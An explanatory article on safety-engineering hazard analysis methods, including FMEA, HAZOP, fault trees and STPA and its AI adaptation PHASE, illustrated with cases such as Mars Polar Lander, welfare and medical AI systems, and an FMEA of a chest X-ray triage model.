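# Hazard analysis techniques from safety engineering applied to AI

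## What hazard analysis is and how its methods explain accidents

Hazard analysis means working out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm and what must be true of the system to prevent it. Engineers developed its main methods between the late 1940s and the early 2000s for missiles, chemical plants, oil platforms and aircraft. They now also use them on systems that contain machine-learning models, such as driver assistance, hospital alerts and software agents that run on language models. In a typical analysis, a small group works through a description of the system and lists the ways it could cause harm, with a safeguard or design requirement for each. The methods differ in what the group looks for because engineers have disagreed about why accidents happen.

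### The basic terms

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as death or injury in a car crash. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches one of the newer methods, let stakeholders name any loss they care about, including leaked data or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough surrounding conditions. For example, a car on a wet motorway may be too close to the one in front to stop in time. Usually this doesn't lead to a loss, because the driver in front would also have to brake hard. The definition is deliberately limited to what designers can influence, and a carmaker has some influence over following distance but none over the other driver.

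A *failure* is a component's inability to do what it should, as when a brake line leaks. Failures can produce hazards, but so can an inattentive driver whose brakes work. *Risk* traditionally combines the likelihood of a loss with its severity. A *safeguard*, or barrier, either prevents the unwanted event, as a distance warning may, or limits the damage, as a seat belt does.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, from which many international standards take their vocabulary, uses an older sense of "hazard": a "potential source of harm". By this definition, the petrol in a car's tank is always a hazard. The narrower sense, in which a hazard is a state of the system, is more useful for design because a designer can forbid a state but can rarely eliminate the fuel.

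Safety and reliability are different properties, though people easily confuse them. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes worked as designed but could not stop the car in the distance left. A car that fails to start one morning in five is unreliable, but it is safe while parked in the drive. The two properties can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse.

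### How the methods arose

In November 1949 the US military issued MIL-P-1629, a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Equipment had come to contain so many parts that nobody could tell by looking which breakdowns mattered. In FMEA the analyst takes the parts one at a time, lists the ways each can fail, and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. Because FMEA considers failures one at a time, it can miss pairs of failures that are harmless singly but disastrous together.

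In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree for the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as an unauthorised launch, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joined by AND and OR. It can also be used to calculate the event's probability. Suppose failures A and B are independent and have probabilities *a* and *b*. If the event needs both, its probability is *ab*, so two failures with a chance of one in a thousand each give one in a million. If either is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), or roughly *a* + *b* when both are small.

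Whether failures are independent matters a great deal, because one malfunction can both create a hazard and disable the safeguard against it. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system of valves and fans for clearing the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

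FMEA and fault trees both focus on things that break. In the 1960s, engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for continuous processes, where a flow that is too fast, too hot or in the wrong direction can wreck the plant. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and temperature. The team then considers whether each resulting deviation could occur and what effects it would have.

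US military aircraft programmes had tended to fly, fix whatever went wrong, and fly again, an approach that would not work for nuclear missiles. In 1969 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard that it has since revised several times. The standard put safety work into the design phase. It required contractors to identify hazards early and to prefer designing a hazard out over adding protective devices, warnings or procedures.

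Bowtie diagrams met a need to show crews, on one page, the barriers meant to protect them from an accident such as a blowout. The unwanted event is in the middle of the diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the barriers are drawn across the lines between them. The origin of these diagrams is uncertain, but they spread in the oil industry, with Shell among the early users, after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people.

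By then software ran much of the equipment. Software does not wear out, and a program can do exactly what its programmers intended and still cause an accident. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, that new technology was changing the causes of accidents and that engineers needed a new model to explain them. She called her model STAMP (system-theoretic accident model and processes). She and her colleagues then built a hazard analysis method on it, called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The older methods remain in use alongside it.

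### Accidents as chains of failures

Most of the older methods are based on a model of an accident as a chain of events. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) includes diagrams of the two best-known versions of this model. Herbert Heinrich's version shows the causes as a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. James Reason's shows an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

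*Engineering a Safer World* works through the chain of events for a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures the tank, and fragments fly out and injure someone. Engineers can prevent the injury by breaking any link in the chain. They can coat the steel, make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts at a safe pressure, lower the operating pressure as the tank ages, or put up a mesh screen. The book grants that this model works well for physical failures of this kind. But the model leaves out why a plant pushed to save money might never lower the operating pressure, or why a change in layout might put workers beside the tank.

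The chain also has no natural beginning. An investigator working backwards has to stop somewhere, and may choose an event because it is familiar, fixable or convenient. In June 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed safely because he was very skilled and the plane was lightly loaded. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Each event in the manufacturer's chain may well have been accurate, but the chain should have started with the aircraft's design instead of the baggage handler.

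Leveson and Thomas point out that studying parts separately and then combining the results is valid only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and it is enough to examine their interactions two at a time. These assumptions held reasonably well for electromechanical equipment, but they hold much less well when software and people continuously adjust to each other.

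### Accidents as a loss of control

STAMP replaces the question of what failed with the question of why control was inadequate. It rests on three ideas.

The basic unit is the *safety constraint*, a condition that the system's behaviour must always satisfy. *Engineering a Safer World* uses a chemical reactor to show how one constraint leads to others. The reactor's temperature must stay below a certain level. The designers decide to limit it with a condenser, so water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. They then decide to have software control the valves, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. A programmer told only to open both valves cannot know that the order matters.

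Constraints are enforced through *hierarchical control*, in which each level constrains the one below. A valve controller governs the reactor, an operator governs the controller, and managers govern the operator, with companies, regulators and legislatures above. Each level sends control actions down and receives feedback from below. Control can be inadequate at any level because nobody is responsible for a constraint, the commands are wrong, the level below does not carry them out, or no feedback reveals these problems. A component failure still counts as a cause in STAMP, but the analyst must also explain why nothing prevented or contained it.

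The third idea is the *process model*, a controller's belief about the state of the thing it controls. For a thermostat this is a temperature and a setting. For an operator it is a mental picture, which may become outdated without adequate feedback. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, the captain assumed that the crew had closed them. He could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. The ship capsized and 193 people died. A few years earlier a sister ship had crossed with its doors open and arrived safely. The open doors were a hazard on both ships, but other conditions also had to be present for them to lead to a loss.

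### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and no signal came after it entered the atmosphere. It transmitted no data during its descent, so any explanation of the loss is an inference. But in the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had little doubt that the probable cause was the descent engines shutting down too early.

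Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the flight software read each sensor a hundred times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt set off the sensors. In tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average, and a signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings.

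The software then stored "touchdown" in a variable. At 40 metres, where the radar enabled engine shutdown, the software checked the sensors. They were no longer signalling touchdown, so it marked them as healthy, but it didn't reset the stored variable. With a healthy sensor, a recorded touchdown and shutdown enabled, all the conditions for cutting the engines were met. The JPL board calculated that the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. It would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. Adding one line of code to reset the variable before each evaluation fixed the problem in the next lander's software. Engineers found the flaw only because someone testing that later lander pressed the touchdown button too soon, let go, and was surprised to see the engines stop anyway.

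Leveson uses the case as her standard example of a *component interaction accident*. The sensors behaved as their engineers expected, and the software met its requirements. A more reliable sensor or processor would not have prevented the accident, because the flaw was in how the two interacted. In STAMP's terms, the software's process model represented the lander as being on the ground while it was still 40 metres up.

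The board's findings show that "every part worked" is a fair description of the hardware but a generous one of the engineering. The system-level requirements barred the software from using touchdown data until the lander was close to the surface, a rule that would have saved the mission had it reached the software specification. Engineers left it out when they wrote that specification, so the software met a specification that was incomplete. A leg test in June 1997 had shown the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review of the touchdown code two weeks later. A full test in June 1998 missed the problem because of a wiring error, and nobody repeated it after the rewiring. These failures arguably strengthen the case for STAMP, which treats requirements, reviews and tests as controls in their own right.

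STPA turns this way of explaining accidents into a four-step procedure for anticipating them. The analysts first agree on the losses and the hazards that lead to them. For the lander, one hazard is striking the surface faster than the legs can bear. They then draw the control structure, in which the flight software commands the engines and the sensors report back. Next, they go through each control action and identify when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. One unsafe control action is "Software commands engine shutdown while the lander is above the surface." Last, they write loss scenarios, which describe why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect. For example, a false signal from an unfolding leg could cause the software to shut down the engines too early.

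### Objections to STAMP

Regulators and project managers often want a number, but STAMP yields no probabilities. An analysis may produce hundreds of scenarios with no estimate of which are likely. Leveson argues that the number was never sound, because failure probabilities make sense for parts that fail at random, and neither software nor people do. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore defines risk by how strongly the controls enforce the safety constraints. The ten-million-hour figure for the aircraft battery illustrates the danger of spurious precision, and she is persuasive on that point. But somebody still has to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they trace back to, which orders them by severity and leaves likelihood to judgement.

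Leveson criticises event chains for depending on where the investigator chooses to begin, but an analyst also chooses where a control structure ends and what it includes. She concedes in her book that the choice of what a model leaves out is arbitrary in most cases, and she makes no exception for STAMP. She argues that the procedure forces analysts to look at several technical and social levels, and that every result traces back to a stated hazard and loss, so a reviewer can at least see what is missing. That helps, but the results still depend on the analyst's skill. Leveson says that in published comparisons with HAZOP, the STPA teams were often inexperienced and did the analysis badly.

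Early arguments for STAMP also criticized the older techniques. *Engineering a Safer World* calls bottom-up techniques such as FMEA "not appropriate for safety analysis", and the 2018 handbook reports that STPA found everything the traditional methods found, and more, in every evaluation. Leveson's 2026 paper is milder. It describes HAZOP as very powerful, presents STAMP as an extension of the old assumptions, and acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. Leveson argues that the chain of failures is a special case of STAMP, so tools built on STAMP can find whatever the older tools find. The logic is fine, but whether a given team does find the same things has to be tested.

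The Mars Polar Lander accident is awkward for both sides because an old method identified the right cause, but the follow-up failed to catch the problem. Before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior specialists drew up a fault tree for the descent that included premature triggering of the touchdown sensor. The contractor's description of the software design and tests satisfied the team.

### What a learned component changes

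The car on the wet motorway might have a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. An example is a model, trained on images, that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. Learned components create problems for both accounts of accidents.

A detector trained on examples has no complete specification. An engineer can write "detect pedestrians" but cannot write down which patterns of pixels count as one. The training examples stand in for that definition, and they are always incomplete. This makes it hard to define failure. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that where no requirements exist, stated or assumed, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. If the detector misses a person in an unusual costume, it is unclear whether it has failed or has behaved as its training led it to. An analyst has to settle this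 before starting an FMEA. A system-level constraint such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian" avoids some of this difficulty, because it is clear however the detector works. But the same problem arises when someone has to turn that constraint into a requirement that the detector can meet and a tester can check.

A learned detector's errors depend on its input. A brake line that fails at random can have a failure rate, but a detector given the same image twice will normally make the same mistake twice. Its average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular foggy road at dusk, where it may be wrong most of the time. Redundancy also helps less, because two copies of one model tend to miss the same pedestrian, and two different models trained on similar data may do so too. Multiplying their error rates, as in a fault tree, can therefore greatly underestimate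 the chance that both fail.

Retraining also changes a model's behaviour. A new version can be more accurate on average but worse on some inputs that the old one handled, even though its name and interface stay the same. A similar problem occurred at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that a catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm up the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years but, as Leveson recounts, nobody repeated the tests. In 2014 the two reacted and the reactor exploded. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For a model that its developers retrain every month, this means checking the assumptions every month.

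## Deciding which losses count, where the system ends and which method to use

Agreeing on which losses count was easy for Mars Polar Lander, because everyone who worked on it wanted it to land intact. It is harder for an image generator or a model that helps a city decide who gets welfare, because the people affected want different things and some don't know the system exists. The analyst also has to decide how much of the surrounding organisation to study, and with which method. The analyst makes these choices before writing down any hazards, and they largely determine which hazards the analysis can find.

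### From stakeholders to losses

In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, the analyst lists the stakeholders, finds out what each values, and rewrites each value as a loss. For example, passengers value their lives, so one loss is death or injury. A loss should not name a component or a cause, so "brake failure" does not belong on the list. If the group decides to exclude a loss, the analyst records the decision.

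Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and wrote up the changes it needed as a guideline called PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems). They chose STPA partly because practitioners had told them they liked a method that starts from harms.

One system was an alert for late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that strikes preterm infants after their first week of life. It was being developed at a Dutch hospital and used linear regression, which combines measurements into a weighted sum. A clinician would decide what to do about each alert. Another system, from a Canadian project, would set an insulin pump's doses by itself. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The third was a text-to-image model that film-makers use for storyboarding, to sketch scenes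 for a client. Both medical systems were still in research, so the analysis of how people would use them is partly guesswork.

The stakeholders for the sepsis alert were the infants, their parents, doctors and nurses, the hospital's management and the development team. The analysts used what these groups value to derive losses such as death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's credibility and a breach of patient privacy. Harm to an infant can result from either a late alert or a false alert that leads to unnecessary antibiotics.

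Some values don't belong on the list of losses. For example, the notes on the insulin pump record that doctors want to maximise their income, but few people would expect a pump to protect that goal. The PHASE guideline suggests listing four to six losses, and never more than ten.

Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three classes. *Safety-critical* losses, the traditional kind, are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. *Performance-related* losses occur when the system works less well than people expect, or when someone loses money or reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses are other harms, such as loss of privacy or autonomy. The storyboarding case has no safety-critical losses, so an analysis limited to that class would have had nothing to examine. It lists losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility, which are sociotechnical, and of efficiency, quality and reputation,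 which are performance-related.

### Harms without physical injury

Researchers use *algorithmic harm* to mean the bad effects people experience when an organisation uses an algorithmic system. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five categories. PHASE includes these categories as a prompt for listing losses.

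*Allocative* harms are the easiest to recognise, because someone misses out on a resource or opportunity. A system might wrongly deny a person welfare, or hide housing advertisements from people of a certain race. *Quality-of-service* harms arise when a system works worse for some groups, for example if speech recognition makes more errors with their voices. *Interpersonal* harms affect relations between people, for example when a system makes harassment easier. *Social system* harms affect society at large, for example when a system widens inequality.

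*Representational* harms concern how a system portrays groups of people, or whether it portrays them at all. One woman planning her wedding told researchers that she searched for lesbian weddings and kept seeing straight ones. A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. *Going PLACES* (2026) drew on participants in the Global South to test text-to-image models. When one prompt described a boy studying physics at a high school in the Indian state of Jharkhand, the model still depicted poverty. The concern is that such images, repeated at scale, reinforce the idea that some groups rank below others or do not exist, even though nobody in these examples loses a job or a benefit.

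It helps to name the harm precisely. *Back to the Communities* (2025) warns that a vague label such as "algorithmic bias" can obscure how serious the consequences are and who suffers them. Such a label also hides differences that affect which safeguards would work. For example, an appeals process can help someone whom a system refuses welfare, but not someone whom an image model never depicts, because there is no decision to appeal.

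### Drawing the boundary

Analysts have to choose where a system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over, because a hazard has to be something that designers can influence. For a nuclear plant, the boundary would include a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a town.

Rismani and colleagues found it unhelpful to draw the system boundary around the model, the obvious choice for an AI system. The developers they consulted said they could see little of what a model had learned internally and could not control it. They did control the choice of data, the measures of success and the filters around the model. PHASE therefore draws boundaries around processes, such as preparing data, developing the model and using the result. The analysts drew three boundaries for each case and a control diagram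 for each boundary, but they stress that other analyses need not use three.

The insulin pump example shows how the choice of boundary affects which hazards analysts find. When they drew the boundary around the working pump, they found 17 unsafe control actions, all functional, such as a dose that is too large or too late. None related directly to a social or ethical risk. They then analysed the design of the learning program and found that developers might train it in a simulation that leaves out under-represented groups of patients, so that it doses those patients badly. Someone who analysed only the working pump could have concluded in good faith that fairness was not a concern.

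A boundary can also be too broad. "Use of a text-to-image tool" covers too many activities for anyone to say who controls what. The analysts narrowed it to one film-maker producing one video for a client, where someone chooses the prompts, sets the filters and decides whether to publish.

A component inside the boundary can change role. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alert, the alert is feedback and the doctor sits at the top of the control diagram. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alert becomes a control action and the software moves above the doctor, even though its code is the same. (Doctors who over-rely on an alert may cause much the same shift without any rule.) PHASE has the analyst draw both versions, because a false alarm is more dangerous as an instruction than as advice.

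PHASE also adds a class of loss scenario in which a model's capabilities change through retraining, an update or wider use, and the safeguards no longer match them. Rismani and colleagues overstate the novelty of this class by calling it unique to AI, since the reactor at Moerdijk exploded after its catalyst had changed but the safety tests had not. However, Shell could have analysed the new catalyst's composition, whereas developers often learn what an updated model can do only by trying it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets two constraints to address the same problem. Safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities, and if the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Meeting either constraint requires measuring those capabilities well.

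### From "loss of diversity" to a filter

The storyboarding case predates PHASE. Researchers had already used FMEA to propose an analysis of "social failure modes", ways a machine-learning system can fail people and not just technically. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) then applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to text-to-image development, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who build or evaluate the models. The paper shows how a loosely defined value such as diversity can lead to something an engineer can fix.

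The artists said they wanted to serve a diverse audience, and the developers said much the same about their users. The analysts recorded this as "loss of diversity". They set the system boundary around data processing, from choosing source datasets to producing the finished training set, and identified a hazard within it: the system creates a training set that is not diverse in representation.

In the control diagram, a responsible-AI team sets requirements for a product team, which designs filters to remove unwanted data. One filter removes non-English text. The product team's action is unsafe if this filter also removes English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained without them may be of little use to artists from those groups.

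The loss scenarios describe how the company might come to use such a filter. The responsible-AI team may have too many reviews and deliver its requirements late, so the product team falls back on default filters. Or the product team may never have explained who would use the tool. The company can control both causes. For example, it could delay the filtering until the requirements arrive, and test each filter on slang and dialect before using it.

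The links in such a chain are judgements. In *Beyond the ML Model*, the training set's lack of diversity also leads to a loss of efficiency, but in the PHASE version of the same case, by the same lead author, it leads to a loss of creativity instead.

Across three stages of development and use, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions. The equal counts mean little, because neither list was meant to be complete. Both methods identified the filter that removes new words, but only STPA produced "the requirements arrive too late", because FMEA examined the filtering steps and not the interactions between teams. The same person led both analyses, though, and nobody checked the findings against failures that later occurred. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) instead derives failure modes from reported incidents. These failures happened,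 but public reports seldom reveal which component or decision was at fault.

### Harms that people disagree about

People disagree about how diverse a training set should be, whereas everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide. Pictures of doctors could reflect today's doctors, the general population or an equal split between groups. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure such disparities but does not settle which reference population suits which context. Offensive images are also hard to count as losses in art, because some artists mean to offend. A critic could reasonably say that STPA does not fit harms like these because it depends on naming states to forbid.

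Rismani and colleagues accept that the harms are contested, but reply that an explicit list of losses makes omissions visible, so that others can challenge them. The contrast with aviation is also weaker than it looks, because although everyone may oppose collisions, somebody still had to choose the minimum distance between aircraft. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described safety as a social construct, made of agreed levels of acceptable risk.

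The reply works only if the analyst records more than a value such as diversity. "The training set is not diverse" is too vague, like "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight", which Leveson and Thomas reject because it does not specify the condition to prevent. The hazard statement needs to include a reference population, a threshold and the name of whoever chose them. People will still disagree, but about a specific definition that a tester can check.

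### Who names the losses

Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses. This leaves out people in none of these groups, such as welfare claimants or people whom an image model caricatures. PHASE has the same gap in practice. Artists took part in the storyboarding case, but in the medical cases the analysts relied on publications, the systems' developers and other researchers for the values they list for patients and parents.

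Lists of harms from the literature are of limited help. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic and Eurocentric, and that a taxonomy can divert attention from harms it omits. The expertise needed to reduce harms effectively and legitimately often lies outside the companies that develop AI, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought outsiders into an STPA of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city judge who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written rules and has no learned component, but the question of who takes part is the same. Two municipal employees, two members of the ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations each marked up a map of the system, which the researchers had drafted largely from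 the city's public register of algorithms.

The civil society staff added complaint routes that the register omitted, and asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software. A member of the ombudsman's staff suggested that out-of-date records could cause errors in the tool's output, and this became part of a loss scenario in which a caseworker wrongly denies benefits. The ombudsman's staff also had doubts about the exercise. One called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person affected. Another noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

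The study is encouraging but has limits. The researchers compared their results with what the register alone revealed, not with what a team of experts would have found. No welfare claimants took part. To keep the task manageable, the researchers asked participants only to map the system and did the rest of the analysis themselves, so the outsiders corrected the diagram but did not choose the losses.

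Even a full record of whose values counted is of little use to people who cannot read it. The register listed the city's two impact assessments but not their findings. When the researchers obtained one, its answer about error rates was that errors occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the team already knows and which hazards it is worried about. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues suggest that people who know a process in detail can run an FMEA on it, while STPA needs someone with a view across teams. They would start STPA earlier, because relations between parts are often harder to change than the parts. Even a thorough FMEA can miss some hazards. Thomas (2024) points out that breaking a system into functions and considering how each could fail does not reveal a function that is missing, or one that is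 unsafe as designed.

Some teams combine methods. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends HAZOP from the finished system to how the model is made, so a team can trace a classifier's poor accuracy back to careless labelling or an attacker's tampering. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, adds FMEA's risk priority numbers to STPA to pick out the most critical results. This gives managers the ranking they want, but the scores are only as good as the guesses they are based on. No method or combination is guaranteed to find every hazard, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) acknowledges this about STPA.

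| Method | Question it answers | Information it needs | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can each part or step fail, and what follows? | A list of parts or steps and what each should do | Failure modes with effects, causes, controls and risk scores | Harm when every part works; combinations of failures |
| HAZOP | How could the system deviate from its intended behaviour? | A fairly detailed design, with the intent of each section | Deviations with causes, consequences and safeguards | Cases where the intent itself is wrong |
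| Bowtie | Which barriers separate the causes of an unwanted event from its consequences? | An unwanted event, its known causes and the existing safeguards | A one-page diagram of barriers | Events nobody has thought of; weaknesses that barriers share |
| STPA | Which control actions could lead to a hazard, and why might they occur? | Agreed losses, a boundary and an outline of who controls what | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety constraints | Likelihood; informal influence between people |
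| PHASE (STPA adapted to AI) | How could the development or use of an AI system lead to a loss, including a social one? | The same as STPA, plus stakeholders' values and how teams build and release the model | STPA's results, with sociotechnical losses and scenarios for changing capabilities | Values of people nobody consulted; causes inside the model |
| HAZOP extended to model development | Which mistakes or attacks during development could make the system deviate? | The system design and the steps of data collection, labelling and training | Deviations traced to human errors and security threats | Harm from a model that works as intended |
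| STPA with risk priority numbers | Which STPA results need attention first? | A finished STPA and a basis for scoring | A ranked list of results | Whatever the STPA missed; uncertainty in the scores |

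## Failure mode and effects analysis, and the flaws in its risk scores

An FMEA is a table with a row for each way a step can go wrong, and most teams score the rows to decide which to fix first. Listing the failures is useful, but the scores are much harder to defend. In 2019 the car industry's handbook replaced the best-known score.

### Filling in the table

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check chest X-rays from its emergency department for a collapsed lung, which can kill a patient who waits too long for treatment. If an image scores above a set threshold, the model moves it to the top of the radiologist's worklist and puts a red flag beside it. Radiologists still read every image, so the model changes only the order in which they read them.

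The team starts with data collection. Its *function* is to supply training images like those the model will process in use. One *failure mode* is that most of the collapsed lungs in the training set already have a chest drain, a tube inserted to let out the trapped air. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) recommends tracing each *effect* both locally and further up the system. Locally, the model learns to recognise the tube. Further up, it misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients, whose images stay in the ordinary queue. The *cause* is that the developers used an archive of images from ward patients. The *existing detection* is an accuracy test on images the model has not seen, but the model does well on it because these images come from the same archive and show the same tubes. The *action* is to add untreated cases and measure accuracy on them separately.

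The team repeats this for every step up to the clinician's screen. A real table would have several rows per step, but one row per step is enough for this example.

| Step and function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data: supply images like those in the emergency department | Most collapsed lungs already have a drain | Model misses untreated patients, who wait | Images came from a ward archive | Accuracy test on the same archive | Add untreated cases and test on them separately |
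| Label data: mark the collapsed lungs | Labels call small collapses normal | Model ignores small collapses, which may grow | Labels came from hurried reports | Second reader checks a sample | Have two radiologists label doubtful images |
| Score the image: pick out urgent cases | Model flags folds of skin | False alarms fill the urgent list and real cases wait | A skin fold looks like the edge of a lung | Radiologists complain | Train on skin folds; track the share of images flagged |
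| Send the result: attach it to the right patient | Result goes to another patient's record | One patient waits; another may get a drain they don't need | Two systems number scans differently | Software compares names and birth dates | Block any result that does not match |
| Show the flag: alert the clinician once | Flag returns after the clinician dismisses it | Clinician wastes time | Screen does not store the dismissal | Clinicians report it | Store the dismissal |

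Finally, the team rates each row from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number* (RPN). A high D means that the failure is hard to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which explains FMEA to people working on responsible machine learning, reverses this scale and gives a 10 to the failures that a team is most likely to detect. A team that multiplied those scores would give easily detected failures a higher priority.

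### What counts as a failure when the model is always wrong on some inputs

Like the pedestrian detector, the X-ray model makes the same mistakes each time it processes the same images, so it doesn't break at a particular moment. The team has to decide what counts as a failure, and published analyses use different definitions.

One answer is to look for failures in the process that made the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts the form of FMEA that carmakers use on production lines. It divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and supplies a table with failure modes and remedies already filled in. For example, if a request for driving data takes too long, the model may train on images from the wrong season, so the request should specify the season. Most of its authors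 work at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and a follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), extends the list of steps after use in practice. The table's rows are easy to act on because someone is usually responsible for each step. But they don't show how often the finished model is wrong, and a model can still make mistakes when every step went well.

The team can instead treat each type of error, such as a missed collapse or a false alarm, as a failure mode. Schmitt and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Salay and colleagues that applied FMEA to a classification model for automated driving. Errors are easy to count in a test, and their effects differ enough to make severity ratings meaningful. The cause column is weak because "the model learned the wrong thing" fits almost every row.

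A third kind of row specifies which people are affected. Suppose the model misses 4% of collapsed lungs overall. If one in ten of the patients with a collapsed lung was X-rayed lying in bed, the model could miss 30% of the cases in that group and only about 1% of the rest. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses an occurrence scale that gives anything above 5% the top score of 10, so a row for bedridden patients would get a 10 while a row for all patients would score lower. A company that audits its own model for fairness needs rows like this because the overall average hides differences between groups. The storyboarding analysis included one for a filter that removes new words used by certain social groups.

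The team also has to say whether the percentage is of X-rays that show a collapsed lung or of all X-rays. If one X-ray in fifty shows a collapsed lung, a model that misses 4% of those X-rays makes this error on only 0.08% of all X-rays, and using the second percentage gives it a much lower occurrence score.

One row can combine all three answers. The failure mode can be an error type in a named group ("misses collapsed lungs in bedridden patients"), and the pipeline step can go in the cause column ("nobody requested images from portable machines"). This produces more rows, but each contains an error that a tester can measure and a cause that a developer can fix.

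### Published analyses

Mercolli and colleagues apply FMEA to a generic workflow in which a model marks possible tumours on a scan and a physician decides what to do. They assume the clinic knows nothing about how the model performs on unusual images. A wrong output from a non-robust model then scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, which multiply to 240, the highest score in their analysis. An input the model was not built for scores 30, and a hardware failure scores 5.

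The paper combines the table with a fault tree. The patient gets the wrong prescription only if the model is wrong *and* the physician doesn't notice, so good checking by physicians can compensate for an unreliable model. In a second round, the clinic could lower the detection score to reflect this. The paper advises against relying on that check alone, which is sensible because physicians may stop looking closely at a model that is usually right. The scores are illustrative, but they show how much the RPN depends on the step in which a failure is listed. The faulty output appears again in the next step as a cause of misinterpretation, this time with an RPN of 120.

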